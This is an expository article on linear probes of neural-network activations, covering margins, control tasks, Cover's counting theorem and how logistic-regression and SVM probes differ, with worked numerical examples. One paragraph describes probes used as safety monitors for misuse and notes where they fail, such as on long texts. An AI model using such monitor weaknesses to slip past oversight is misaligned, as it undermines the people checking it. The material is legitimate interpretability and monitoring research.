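# Linear probes and geometric measures of separability: why probe accuracy can level off while representations keep changing

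## What does a linear probe measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether it contains some piece of information. For example, a probe might use a language model's internal activity to predict a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is true. If the probe predicts correctly on new inputs, researchers commonly conclude that the network represents the information, and they take the probe's accuracy as a measure of how well. Geometric measures of separability describe the shape of the same activity, such as how far apart two classes lie or how much they mix. The two kinds of measure can disagree once accuracy nears its maximum, because the shape can keep changing.

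### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new one. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. It is a vector *h* with *d* entries, or equivalently a point in *d*-dimensional space.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate activation for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a vector that represents the token alone, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes the new vector as the sum of the old vector, the output of attention (which brings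 in information from other tokens) and the output of an MLP (a small network that works on each token separately). The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Two properties of this design matter for probing. First, what a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a probe may find information many layers after the one that computed it. Second, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. A probe therefore looks for a direction in the space, since there is no reason to expect a concept to correspond to any single coordinate.

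A "concept" here is just a set of labels, such as noun and verb, that the researcher assigns to a collection of inputs. The labels divide the activations into clouds of points, one per class.

### Training and testing a probe

The researcher runs the network over the labelled inputs, saves one layer's activation for each, and holds out some of the examples. The probe trains on the rest while the network's weights stay frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses a probe of the form softmax(*Wh* + *b*), which multiplies the activation *h* by a table of weights *W*, adds a constant *b* for each class, and converts the results into probabilities. Training adjusts *W* and *b* so that the correct labels get high probability. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

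Training accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the examples used to fit the probe. Held-out accuracy is the share on examples set aside, so it tests whether the probe's rule carries over to new inputs. The gap between them can be very large. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features will overfit. Some early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier they studied, have a few million features, so they gave each probe a random sample of 1,000. Decodability, the usual word for what a probe establishes, refers to held-out performance.

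Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading at each layer without changing the network. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, the probes' held-out error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, but they can make it easier for a linear rule to use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same picture as raw computer code, in which a person could not quickly recognize the lion. A low probe score therefore does not prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

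### The decision rule and the margin

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the probe computes a single score,

*w · h + b*,

by multiplying each entry of the activation by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The points where the score is exactly zero form a hyperplane: a single point if the activations lie on a line, a straight line if they lie in a plane, and a flat boundary of the same kind in higher dimensions.

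Two classes are linearly separable if some choice of *w* and *b* puts every point on its correct side, that is, if

*yᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)* > 0 for every example *i*,

where *yᵢ* is the label of example *i*. Taken strictly, this is a yes-or-no property of a particular set of points. Many authors also use the word for a matter of degree. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-III*, for instance, treat rising held-out probe accuracy in an image model as rising linear separability. Accuracy counts how many points satisfy the inequality, and it makes no difference to the count whether a point clears the boundary by a hair or by a mile.

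The margin is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point:

margin = the smallest value of *yᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)* / ‖*w*‖ over all examples,

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. If the classes are separable at all, many hyperplanes will usually separate them, and the margin of the two classes means the widest one that any hyperplane achieves.

Four points in one dimension are enough to show the difference. At an early stage, class A sits at 1 and 2 and class B at −1 and −2. Later, class A sits at 3 and 4 and class B at −3 and −4. The best boundary is at zero both times.

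| Stage | Class A | Class B | Accuracy | Margin | Largest norm | Margin ÷ largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1, 2 | −1, −2 | 100% | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Later | 3, 4 | −3, −4 | 100% | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The last two columns are needed because the raw margin depends on the scale of the activations. If the network doubled all its activations, the earlier points would move to 2, 4, −2 and −4, and the margin would double to 2 even though the points were arranged the same way. Dividing the margin by the largest norm, which is the distance from zero to the farthest point, removes this effect, so the doubled points still give 0.5. In the table, the scaled margin rises to 0.75, so the classes have moved apart relative to the overall scale of the activations.

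The difference can affect how the probe classifies new inputs. Suppose a new example of class A lies 1.5 units below the known class A example closest to the decision boundary. The probe misclassifies it in the earlier arrangement, where it lands at −0.5, but classifies it correctly in the later one, where it lands at 1.5. If the held-out set contains no such example, accuracy is 100% in both cases.

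### What researchers use probes to claim

Hewitt and Liang (2019) report in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that the first studies of this kind applied linear classifiers to word vectors in 2015. A year later, two groups working on language, and Alain and Bengio working on vision, independently probed the intermediate layers of deep networks. Studies of part of speech, sentence length, word meaning and similar properties soon followed.

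The claims have since become more ambitious. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) list studies that decoded the depth of words in a syntax tree, the truthfulness of statements, and coordinates in space and time. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases in arithmetic (89%) were decodable. It also reports that the directions for most pairs of concepts overlap more than they would by chance, because related quantities in a sum depend on the same digits. A high score for one concept is therefore not evidence of structure specific to that concept.

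Probes also serve as monitors. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using probes to detect attempts to misuse Google's models, for example for cyberattacks. The probes trained on short texts failed on very long ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in one test set.

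A probe used as a monitor mostly needs to score well on realistic data, but a claim about what the network represents needs more evidence. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that researchers too readily infer from high accuracy that a network represents a property, since any sufficiently rich set of features allows a linear readout, even the features of a random network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, take high accuracy to show that a property is decodable, but not that the model uses it.

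### Control tasks and selectivity

In a language task, testing a probe on held-out sentences guards against memorising whole sentences but not individual words, because most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences. If "dog" was usually a noun in training, the probe can learn to label it as a noun and score well without using any grammatical information the network has computed.

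Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can score by memorizing labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can score well only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. They then trained a second probe of the same type on the random labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control task.

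They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two main layers, and on an untrained network of the same kind that takes ELMo's basic word vectors as input.

| Activations | Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
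| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the first layer, the linear and nonlinear probes have nearly the same accuracy, but the nonlinear probe can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracies all lie within one point of each other, and the untrained network nearly matches the second layer. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relies on it.

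*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks assume a representation cannot encode the random labels, so that any success on them must come from the probe. But a control label is a fixed function of the word, so an activation that preserves the word's identity also preserves the label, in a scrambled form. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is too powerful or that the layer keeps word identity in an accessible form.

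This ambiguity affects a recent study of modern language models, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models, up to Llama 3.1 8B, for two properties of a word: its inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. On English, linear probes for inflection reached accuracies of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer, with selectivity around 0.4 to 0.6. For lexemes, accuracy in the early layers was almost as high, 0.8 to 1.0, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations drive most of the early lexeme score. That may be right, but the written word very nearly determines the lexeme, so the probe has to learn almost the same thing in the real task and the control task. The inflection result is easier to interpret because many different words share each inflection label, and the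 control task's random labels break up that pattern.

A control has to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Early positions in the chain succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still scored higher than the control on AUROC, a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average margin was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

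### A score that stands still

Selectivity improves on raw accuracy, but it is the difference between two accuracies, so it is still based on counting points on the correct side of a boundary. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) observes that most probing studies report only accuracy and discard the probe's weights, which contain the information about direction.

Probe accuracy often levels off in the middle of a network. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), probes for the latent variables behind a sentence reached their full accuracy by the middle layer in both six-layer and twelve-layer networks, although later layers keep adding to the residual stream. Accuracy also levels off during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*,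 Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two language models. For several concepts, the probe score rose and levelled off while the training loss's sensitivity specifically to the concept's directions rose to a peak and fell, sometimes more than once.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a probe trained on a base model scored about as well on two models derived from it, even though the direction for harmful requests had turned by up to 35 degrees. In Chun and colleagues' reasoning experiments, probes could still decode an intermediate result with more than 90% accuracy two steps after the model had computed it. By then, manifold capacity, a geometric measure of how easily the classes can be separated, had dropped almost to its random baseline.

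Probe accuracy can therefore stay the same while the representations change. In the example with four points on a line, classes A and B moved farther apart, but accuracy was 100% both before and after, so the change could not be detected from accuracy alone.

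## Why does probe accuracy reach a ceiling?

### Accuracy counts sides, not distances

In the example of four points on a line, the two classes did not overlap, so accuracy was at its maximum from the start. When classes do overlap, accuracy approaches its maximum gradually. Suppose the two classes are equally common, their means are a distance Δ apart, and the activations of each class form a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the means, perpendicular to the line joining them.

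Each mean lies Δ/2 from this boundary. The probe misclassifies a point only if the point strays more than Δ/2 from its own mean toward the other class. The best possible accuracy is therefore

accuracy = Φ(Δ/2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, because only a point's position along the line between the means matters.

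| Distance between means (Δ) | Best accuracy | Expected errors in 256 test items | Chance of no errors in 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 99.87% | 0.35 | 71% |
| 8 | 99.997% | 0.008 | 99% |

Moving the class means from 2 to 4 standard deviations apart raises accuracy from 84.1% to 97.7%. Moving them from 4 to 8 adds only 2.3 percentage points, and moving them from 8 to 9 would add about 0.003. The curve flattens in the same way whether the distance grows across layers or across training checkpoints.

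Near the ceiling, accuracy also depends very little on the probe's direction. If the weight vector makes an angle θ with the line between the means, and the boundary still passes through the midpoint, accuracy is Φ(Δ cos θ / 2). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reported rotations of up to 35 degrees for harmful requests. A 35-degree rotation lowers accuracy by almost three points, to 94.9%, when Δ = 4, but accuracy is still 99.95% when Δ = 8.

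Real activations rarely form round Gaussian clouds, and if the clouds have heavier tails, errors disappear more slowly as the means move apart. Accuracy still levels off whatever the clouds' shape, because it doesn't depend on how far each point lies from the boundary.

### A test set has limited resolution

Researchers estimate accuracy from a finite number of test items. With 256 items, the score moves in steps of 0.39 percentage points, so it cannot fall between 99.6% and 100%.

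A perfect score on 256 independent items rules out only error rates above about 1.2% at the usual 95% level. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *e*)²⁵⁶, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 1.2%. In the Gaussian example, that error rate corresponds to means about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a perfect score is compatible with a distance of 5, 8 or 50 standard deviations.

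Comparisons between layers have the same problem. Suppose a probe at one layer classifies all 256 test items correctly and a probe at another layer gets five wrong, for an accuracy of 98.0%. This difference could easily be chance. If the two probes were equally good, five disagreements would all favor the same probe one time in 16, which is too often to meet the 5% standard. Six would all favor the same probe one time in 32, which would meet it.

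More test items help, but the number needed grows quickly with Δ. Ruling out the error rate at Δ = 6 takes about 2,200 items with no mistakes, and ruling out the rate at Δ = 8 takes about 95,000.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five probing methods on six language models and six datasets. Their own method is a logistic-regression probe that penalizes large weights, and they tune the strength of the penalty on validation data. On the Cities dataset, which consists of true and false statements about cities, every method scored between 97.9% and 99.9% on every model at the layer that did best on validation data. The tuned logistic probe reached 99.5% on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 99.9% on a Llama model with 70 billion. Its scores averaged over all layers were 88.1% and 96.5%, so the two models differed by 8.4 percentage points on average but by only 0.4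 at the best layer.

All these calculations assume that the test items are independent, which is often false. On CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, the tuned probe beat a nonlinear method called xRFM by 1.94 points at the best layer. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with all statements about the same subject in the same part of the split, the lead shrank to 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.61.

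### In high dimensions, separation is cheap

Training accuracy often reaches 100% regardless of the concept being probed, because a hyperplane in a space with enough dimensions can separate a small set of points however they are labeled.

The information theorist Thomas Cover published the exact count in 1965. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, restate his theorem for *n* points in *d* dimensions. The points must be in general position, which means that every subset of at most *d* of them is linearly independent. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide the points into two labelled classes. The number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

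*C*(*n*, *d*) = 2 × [ (*n*−1 choose 0) + (*n*−1 choose 1) + … + (*n*−1 choose *d*−1) ],

where (*a* choose *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items out of *a*. For three points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's proof, which adds the points one at a time. Take any separable labelling of the first *n* points and add a new point. If one of the separating hyperplanes can pass exactly through the new point, then tilting it very slightly puts the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that yield two is *C*(*n*, *d*−1). This gives the rule

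*C*(*n*+1, *d*) = *C*(*n*, *d*) + *C*(*n*, *d*−1),

and applying it repeatedly produces the formula.

Dividing *C*(*n*, *d*) by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that are separable. It equals the probability that *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most *d* − 1 heads, which makes two cases easy to see:

- If *n* is at most *d*, there are too few tosses to produce more than *d* − 1 heads. The probability is 1, so every labelling is separable.
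- If *n* = 2*d*, there are 2*d* − 1 tosses, and getting at most *d* − 1 heads is exactly as likely as getting at most *d* − 1 tails. The probability is 1/2, so half of the labellings are separable.

The share of labellings that are separable drops abruptly around *n* = 2*d* when *d* is large. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes the limit as a step function. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a language model's residual stream, more than 99.9% of the labellings of 7,900 points are separable, but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 8,500 points are.

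A probe usually also has a constant term *b*, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. Häberle and Bölcskei handle this by giving every point an extra coordinate equal to 1, which replaces *d* with *d* + 1 in the count of separable labellings. According to a lemma in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013), no arrangement of points exceeds this count.

Some arrangements of points allow fewer separable labellings. Points that all lie in a smaller subspace violate general position, which *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls a rather weak condition. Cover's formula then holds with the dimension of the subspace in place of *d*. If activations with 4,096 entries lay exactly in a 100-dimensional subspace, half of all labellings would be separable at 200 examples instead of 8,192, and separating several hundred examples would be unlikely by chance. If the activations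 lie only approximately in the subspace, their small deviations from it still count as extra dimensions. A hyperplane can use these deviations to separate the points, though perhaps with a tiny margin, and Cover's formula counts a labelling as separable however small the margin is.

A typical probing experiment has a few hundred prompts and thousands of dimensions, so *n* is well below *d*. If the points are in general position, a linear probe can then fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so perfect training accuracy gives no information about the concept.

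### How often real activations are separable

Gao and colleagues checked separability directly on the training data for their six datasets, at 28 layers each. They rescaled every coordinate to the same spread and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier fitted to leave a wide gap between the classes. They ran it with three very large penalties on training errors (10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸) and counted a layer as separable if any of the three runs made no training errors.

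As a second check, they ran a perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts its weights after each mistake, for up to 2,000 passes through the data. The last column of the table gives the tuned logistic probe's held-out accuracy at its best layer in their main experiment, as a range from the lowest-scoring of the six models to the highest.

| Dataset | Task | Separable layers (SVM) | Separable layers (perceptron) | Held-out accuracy |
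|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | sarcastic headlines | 28 of 28 | 28 | 89.6–96.5% |
| STSA | positive or negative reviews | 26 of 28 | 25 | 93.2–94.8% |
| Cities | true or false statements | 26 of 28 | 25 | 98.8–99.9% |
| HateXplain | hateful posts | 26 of 28 | 23 | 74.1–79.0% |
| Common | true or false common claims | 24 of 28 | 23 | 71.6–74.6% |
| CounterFact | true or false facts | 22 of 28 | 20 | 80.0–90.9% |
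| All | | 152 of 168 | 144 | |

The SVM separated the classes in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer (90.5%). Cities and HateXplain have the same number of separable layers, but held-out scores are nearly perfect for Cities and below 80% for HateXplain. Training separability is therefore a poor predictor of how well a probe will do on new examples.

Gao and colleagues report that a nontrivial share of the runs ended with a warning that the solver had not converged, so they treat the result as a diagnostic, not proof. The warnings matter mainly for the 16 failures, because a solver that stops early can miss a separating hyperplane that exists. The successes still hold, since a hyperplane that makes no training errors separates the classes even if the solver had not finished. The true number of separable layers may therefore be higher than 152. The perceptron's lower count fits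 this explanation, because the perceptron can need very many corrections when the margin is small relative to the size of the activations.

The description of the check omits the model and the number of training examples, so we cannot use Cover's formula to calculate how many of the 152 successes were guaranteed in advance. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would answer this. If the shuffled labels were separable just as often, the successes would not be evidence that the representations encode the real labels.

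### What held-out accuracy does and does not fix

With enough dimensions, a linear probe can separate training items even if their labels are random. Held-out accuracy avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides each label, the training set doesn't help predict the labels of new items, so the expected held-out accuracy is 50% in any number of dimensions. The chance of getting at least 60% of 256 held-out items right is less than one in a thousand. A high held-out score therefore shows that the labels follow some pattern in the activations, although that pattern may be a shortcut of the kind that control tasks are designed to detect.

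Another of Cover's results explains why success on new items is informative. Häberle and Bölcskei call a new point ambiguous if some of the hyperplanes that separate the training set put it in one class and others put it in the other. For a randomly chosen separable labelling in a high-dimensional space, a new point is almost certainly ambiguous as long as *n* is below 2*d*. Above 2*d*, the probability that it is ambiguous is 1/(*n*/*d* − 1), which is one half at *n* = 3*d* and one ninth at *n* = 10*d*. So with a few hundred examples and thousands of dimensions, separating the training set does not determine how to classify new points. If a probe classifies them well, that must be because of how the real classes are arranged and which separating hyperplane training produces.

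Held-out accuracy still depends only on which side of the boundary each item falls on, and it is still measured on a finite test set. In the Gaussian example, the percentages and the expected errors are both for new items, and both still level off.

A held-out score can also level off well below 100%, as it does on HateXplain. One possible cause is a shortage of training data. Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. A predictor derived from their theory, in which accuracy depends on the ratio *n*/*d*, had a median correlation of 0.90 with the measured accuracy. This correlation is somewhat inflated because, for each combination, they reported the result at the penalty strength where the predictor ranked the accuracies best.

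Noisy labels are another possible cause. In the theoretical model that Gao and colleagues use, each input has a true score *s*, and its label is positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so inputs with scores near zero get almost random labels. If the scores average zero and have a standard deviation of 2, even a probe with the right direction matches the label only about 78% of the time. Judgments about hateful language plausibly contain this kind of noise, and changing the geometry of the activations would not remove it.

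### When AUC helps

Many studies report AUC, also written AUROC, instead of accuracy or alongside it. AUC is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative item in which the positive item has the higher score. It does not depend on where the probe places its boundary. If a new kind of text raised all the scores by the same amount, accuracy could fall to 50% while AUC stayed the same. AUC is also more useful when one class is rare. If 95% of requests are harmless, a monitor that labels everything harmless is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

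AUC can also differ between probes with the same accuracy. A test set with 128 items in each class contains 16,384 positive-negative pairs. If a probe misclassifies only one item, a positive one, its accuracy is 99.6%. Its AUC is 0.9999 if that item scores below just one negative item, but 0.992 if it scores below all of them.

AUC loses this advantage when accuracy reaches 100%, because every positive item then scores above every negative one and AUC is exactly 1. For the two Gaussian classes, AUC equals Φ(Δ/√2), which is 0.921 at Δ = 2, 0.998 at Δ = 4 and 0.99999 at Δ = 6. At each of these distances, AUC is closer to its maximum than accuracy is.

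Other scores that count points have the same limit. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose one that treats the two classes differently. The boundary must keep every point of a target class on one side. The score is 1 minus a fraction, which is the fewest competing points that can remain on that side divided by the number of points in the target class. If each class has 10 points and two competing points can't be excluded, the score is 0.8. Wei and colleagues prove that the score never exceeds the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach on the same points, and that the two are equal exactly when the classes are linearly separable, in which case both are 1.

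The score also provably stays the same under any affine map that sends different points to different places, such as stretching the space along one direction. The best linear accuracy does too, because the boundary can move with the points. Such a map could make the gap between two separable classes a hundred times smaller relative to their overall spread, and both scores would still be 1.

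## How do logistic-regression and hard-margin SVM probes differ?

A logistic-regression probe and a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) use the same linear decision rule but differ in how they choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* during training. Logistic regression chooses them to give the correct labels high probability, while the SVM chooses the separating hyperplane with the widest margin. On separable data both reach 100% training accuracy, but their weights can point in different directions.

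### The two objectives

Write *mᵢ* for *yᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)*, which is positive when the probe classifies example *i* correctly. Logistic regression minimizes the average loss, also called the cross-entropy:

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*mᵢ*)).

The hard-margin SVM solves a different problem:

minimize ‖*w*‖² subject to *mᵢ* ≥ 1 for every example *i*.

At the solution, the nearest points have *mᵢ* = 1, so they lie 1/‖*w*‖ from the hyperplane. The shortest weight vector that meets the constraints therefore gives the widest margin.

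On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum. With one point at +1, one at −1 and *b* = 0, each point's loss is log(1 + exp(−*w*)), which is 0.0067 at *w* = 5 and 0.000045 at *w* = 10. Increasing *w* always lowers the loss but leaves the boundary at zero. The final training loss and the length of the weight vector therefore mostly reflect how long training ran.

Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖*w*‖² restores a finite solution, which is one reason Gao and colleagues use it. In the two-point example, the best *w* is 0.40 at λ = 1 and 3.36 at λ = 0.01. The hard-margin SVM gives *w* = 1 and has no penalty strength to choose.

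### Where gradient descent ends up

The length of the weights grows without limit, but their direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that unpenalized logistic regression, trained by gradient descent with a small enough step size, converges to the direction of the hard-margin SVM. After *t* steps the weights are

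*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + *ρ*(*t*),

where *ŵ* is the SVM solution and the remainder *ρ*(*t*) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term keeps growing, so it eventually determines the direction.

This follows from the gradient, in which each example pulls the weights toward *yᵢhᵢ* with strength 1/(1 + exp(*mᵢ*)), which is close to exp(−*mᵢ*) when *mᵢ* is large. An example with *mᵢ* = 5 therefore pulls about 150 times as hard as one with *mᵢ* = 10. As the scores grow, nearly all of the pull comes from the examples nearest the boundary, which are the ones that determine the SVM.

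A small example shows how slow this is. Class A has points at (2, 3) and (2, −1), and class B has their negatives, (−2, −3) and (−2, 1). The maximum-margin direction is the first axis, with a margin of 2. The table shows gradient descent on the average loss, starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 1.

| Steps | Training accuracy | Loss | Angle from SVM direction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
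| 1 | 100% | 0.12 | 26.6° | 1.34 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.021 | 10.9° | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.00025 | 3.9° | 1.93 |
| 1 million | 100% | 0.00000025 | 2.1° | 1.96 |
| 1 billion | 100% | 0.00000000025 | 1.4° | 1.97 |

Between step 1,000 and step one billion, the loss falls by a factor of a million, but the probe turns only 2.5 degrees. This matches the rates Soudry and colleagues derived, in which the loss shrinks like 1/*t* while the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log *t*. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes the weight vector in late training as growing longer while slowly rotating.

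Gradient descent from zero weights initially counts every example equally, so when the classes are the same size, its first step points along the difference between the class means. If training stops early, the probe's direction lies somewhere between the mean difference and the maximum-margin direction. A very strong penalty on the weights also keeps the direction near the mean difference, and as the penalty strength λ shrinks to zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin one, according to an earlier result that Soudry and colleagues cite. Two logistic probes can therefore both reach 100% accuracy and have quite different directions.

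The theorem has limits that matter for probing:

- **The optimizer.** Soudry and colleagues also trained with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. On a small dataset, Adam separated the classes but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.
- **The loss.** Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result covers a large family of losses but fails for those that fall too slowly as the score grows.
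- **The constant term.** If *b* is the weight on an extra coordinate equal to 1, the limit minimizes ‖*w*‖² + *b*², which is not quite the standard SVM.

Early stopping based on validation loss can also end training too soon. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, which raises the loss. The researchers recommend monitoring validation error instead.

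### What the SVM depends on

The SVM's weights are a sum over training examples,

*w* = Σ *αᵢ yᵢ hᵢ*, with every *αᵢ* ≥ 0.

Only examples exactly at the margin can have a positive *αᵢ*, and these are called support vectors. In the earlier example, with class A at 1 and 2 and class B at −1 and −2, the support vectors are the points at 1 and −1, the boundary is at zero and the margin is 1. Moving the point at 2 out to 200 changes neither the boundary nor the margin.

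A single unusual point near the boundary has the opposite effect. If class A gains a point at −0.5, the boundary moves to −0.75 and the margin falls from 1 to 0.25. If someone mislabels a point at −1.5 as class A, no boundary separates the classes and the SVM has no solution. In thousands of dimensions a solution usually still exists, because points are easier to separate there, but the hyperplane has to tilt to put the mislabeled point on class A's side. Logistic regression with a penalty is less sensitive to such points, because the gradient of each example's loss with respect to its logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

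The SVM's decision rule also depends on the units of each coordinate. Suppose class A has points at (1, 3) and (3, 1), and class B has points at (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). The SVM predicts class A when *x₁* + *x₂* > 0. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, retrain the SVM and convert back to the original units, the rule becomes 3*x₁* + 100*x₂* > 0, and its direction has turned by 43 degrees. Both rules classify the training points perfectly, but they assign a new point at (4, −1) to different classes.

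Gao and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training set before fitting their penalized probe, then convert the weights back. This stops a few coordinates with large values from dominating the fit. It also gives small coordinates more influence, so margins measured before and after this step are not comparable.

Dividing the margin by the largest norm corrects for the overall scale of the activations but not for a shared offset. In the later stage of the four-point example, adding 100 to every point leaves the gap unchanged, but the largest norm becomes 104 and the scaled margin drops from 0.75 to 0.03. Subtracting the overall mean from every point before scaling avoids this.

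When the classes are not separable, researchers use a soft-margin SVM, which minimizes

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *mᵢ*).

The second term, the hinge loss, penalizes each example that scores below 1, and *C* sets the weight of that penalty. With a very large *C*, the solution approaches the hard-margin SVM if one exists. If some points violate the margin, 1/‖*w*‖ is no longer the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, so reporting it as the margin between the classes would be misleading.

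*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trained a hinge-loss probe and a logistic probe that differed only in their objective. SVM scores are not probabilities, so *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts the scores into probabilities.

### When nearly every point is a support vector

The picture of a boundary resting on a few nearby points comes from low dimensions. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, quote a formula for separable data drawn from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. When δ = *n*/*d* is small, the typical share of examples that are support vectors is about

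1 − √(2δ/π) · exp(−1/(2δ)).

With 256 examples in 2,048 dimensions this is 99.5%, or all but one or two of them.

With still more dimensions, every example becomes a support vector. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that for such Gaussian data the change is sharp, at around *d* = 2*n* log *n*, or about 2,840 dimensions for 256 examples. Every example then has *mᵢ* = 1, so all lie at the same distance from the hyperplane. The SVM gives the same solution as ordinary least-squares regression on the labels, which is the shortest weight vector that fits them exactly.

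This makes the margin depend on all the examples, and the margin is positive even when the labels are meaningless. For Gaussian points with random labels and *n* well below *d*, it is roughly 1/√*n* of a typical point's norm. In 4,096 dimensions, that ratio is about 0.06 with 256 examples and 0.12 with 64. Margins are therefore comparable only between probes trained on the same number of examples, and a small positive margin is not evidence of a concept.

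Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), activations with 8,192 entries had an effective dimensionality below 100. Ardeshir and colleagues show that when the variance is uneven, the condition depends on effective dimensions of this kind instead of *d*. So probes on language models may have far fewer support vectors than the Gaussian formula predicts. They are easy to count because the SVM solver returns the *αᵢ*.

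### Equal accuracy, different directions

In the two-dimensional example with class A at (2, 3) and (2, −1), the difference between the class means points along (2, 1), which is 26.6 degrees from the SVM direction. Both directions separate the classes perfectly, with a margin of 1.34 for the mean difference and 2 for the SVM, so accuracy alone can't determine which better describes the concept.
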